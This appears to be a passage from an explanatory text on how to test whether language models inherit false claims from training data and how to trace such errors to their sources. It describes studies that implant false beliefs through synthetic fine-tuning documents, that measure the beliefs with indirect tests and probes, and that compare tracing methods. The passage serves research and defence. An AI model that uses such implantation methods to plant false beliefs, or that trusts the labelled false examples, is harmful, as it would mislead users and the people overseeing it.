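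Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of this kind in *Believe It or Not* by deliberately putting 24 false claims into language models. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing selected parameters, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

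They then tested the claim indirectly in three ways:

1. They gave the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven.
2. They asked about a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens.
3. They asked for a rough estimate that depends on it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

Another language model classified each response as fitting the true or the false claim, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. False claims introduced through the prompt or the invented documents affected all three kinds of answer, though the most absurd claims had less effect. Parameter editing did poorly. Slocum and colleagues say it often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences.

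The researchers also challenged the models, either by telling them that they had recently been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Claims given in a prompt often disappeared, but most of those learned from invented documents survived. Longer reasoning didn't help either, at least up to 1,200 tokens with Qwen3-32B. In one case the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

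A single test can miss an inherited error. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A tester who tried only the second task would have concluded that the model had not inherited the error.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a claim this way doesn't show that the model treats it as false, because the probe may be responding to some peculiarity of the invented documents.

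Inherited errors may be less firmly established than these implanted ones, because training data that contains a popular myth usually also contains correct texts on the same subject, whereas the 40,000 documents all supported one story. Indirect tests also need a comparison with a model that never learned the claim. In this study, the unmodified model's answers about recent events often fitted the false version because the real events had been surprising. Testers should also avoid questions that somebody has probably answered in print, since the model could recite that answer without reasoning from the false claim.

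### Tracing an error to its documents

The simplest way to find the source of an error that a model repeats is to search its training text for the claim. This fails if the model has paraphrased the claim or combined it with something else.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how well tracing works when the right source is known. They used language models to write 3,537 articles about invented people, places and events, and continued training nine open models on these articles and reworded versions of them. They then asked these nine models questions about the articles and used 13 methods to rank the documents by how likely each was to support the answer.

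Eleven of the methods were existing ways of searching text. The best of the new methods was a small network trained on answers with known sources. Its training also included decoys, copies of an article with the crucial facts changed or removed, so that it would learn to look for more than a shared subject. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

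| How the researchers asked | Best text search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

Tracing therefore works worst on indirect questions, which best show whether a false claim affects a model's reasoning. A tester can instead trace a direct statement of the claim, if the model will produce one.

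The results are likely to be better than a developer would get with ordinary training data, because the right document was always among the candidates, there were only thousands of candidates, and the network had learned from answers whose sources the researchers knew. A high rank also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, since a document can support an answer that the model learned somewhere else. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence for a person to inspect.

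Thousands of documents may support the same answer about a common myth, so knowing which dataset they came from is more useful than identifying individual documents. DebugLM, a method by Mo and colleagues, trains the model on each example twice, once normally and once with a special token before the question and the dataset's name after the answer. When a developer later adds the token to a question, the model gives an answer followed by the name of a dataset.

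With five datasets, DebugLM named the right one about 96 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with a billion parameters, trained to recognise the datasets, did slightly better at about 98 per cent. In a harder test, where each answer combined facts from two sources, DebugLM named both sources at least once in ten attempts for more than 99 per cent of the questions, compared with about 95 per cent for the classifier. This scoring doesn't penalise naming a wrong source as well.

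The five datasets covered very different subjects, including invented authors, medical advice and harmful requests, so the model could often have named the dataset from the subject alone. Tracing an inherited error is harder when a forum and a reference site both discuss goldfish and only one is usually wrong. Mo and colleagues did not test that case directly. They acknowledge that the method cannot be added to a model after training and may not scale to millions of overlapping sources. Someone could also deliberately train a model to name the wrong source.

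To find out whether a source caused an error, a developer can train two small models that differ only in whether their data include that source. In the earlier example, removing the forum should lower the probability of the goldfish myth from 0.70 to about 0.07. If the probability doesn't fall, the model also learned the myth elsewhere. The comparison needs several training runs of each kind because even models trained on the same data differ a little by chance. The result may not hold for a large model.

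### What each result supports

| Result | What the tester can conclude | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on held-out labels | The model predicts the recorded labels well | The model and the labels share errors |
| Known errors repeated much more often than other mistakes | The model has probably learned something that produces them | The questions are unusually misleading |
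| A popular myth in answer to a direct question | Users who ask in that way will get the myth | The wording invited folklore |
| Indirect answers that fit the false claim | The claim probably influences other work | The model learned those answers separately, or would have given them anyway |
| A document at the top of a trace | The document is worth reading | The model learned the claim from another text |
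| An error that disappears when training leaves out one source | The source contributed to the error in a model of that size | Chance differences between training runs |

A model that repeats none of 60 known errors may still repeat others. The 95 per cent upper limit on its repeat rate is about 5 per cent, provided the 60 are a random sample of the errors in question. The sample can only include errors that somebody has found. Testers who share an error with the training sources would mark it correct in every test described here until someone checked it against different evidence.
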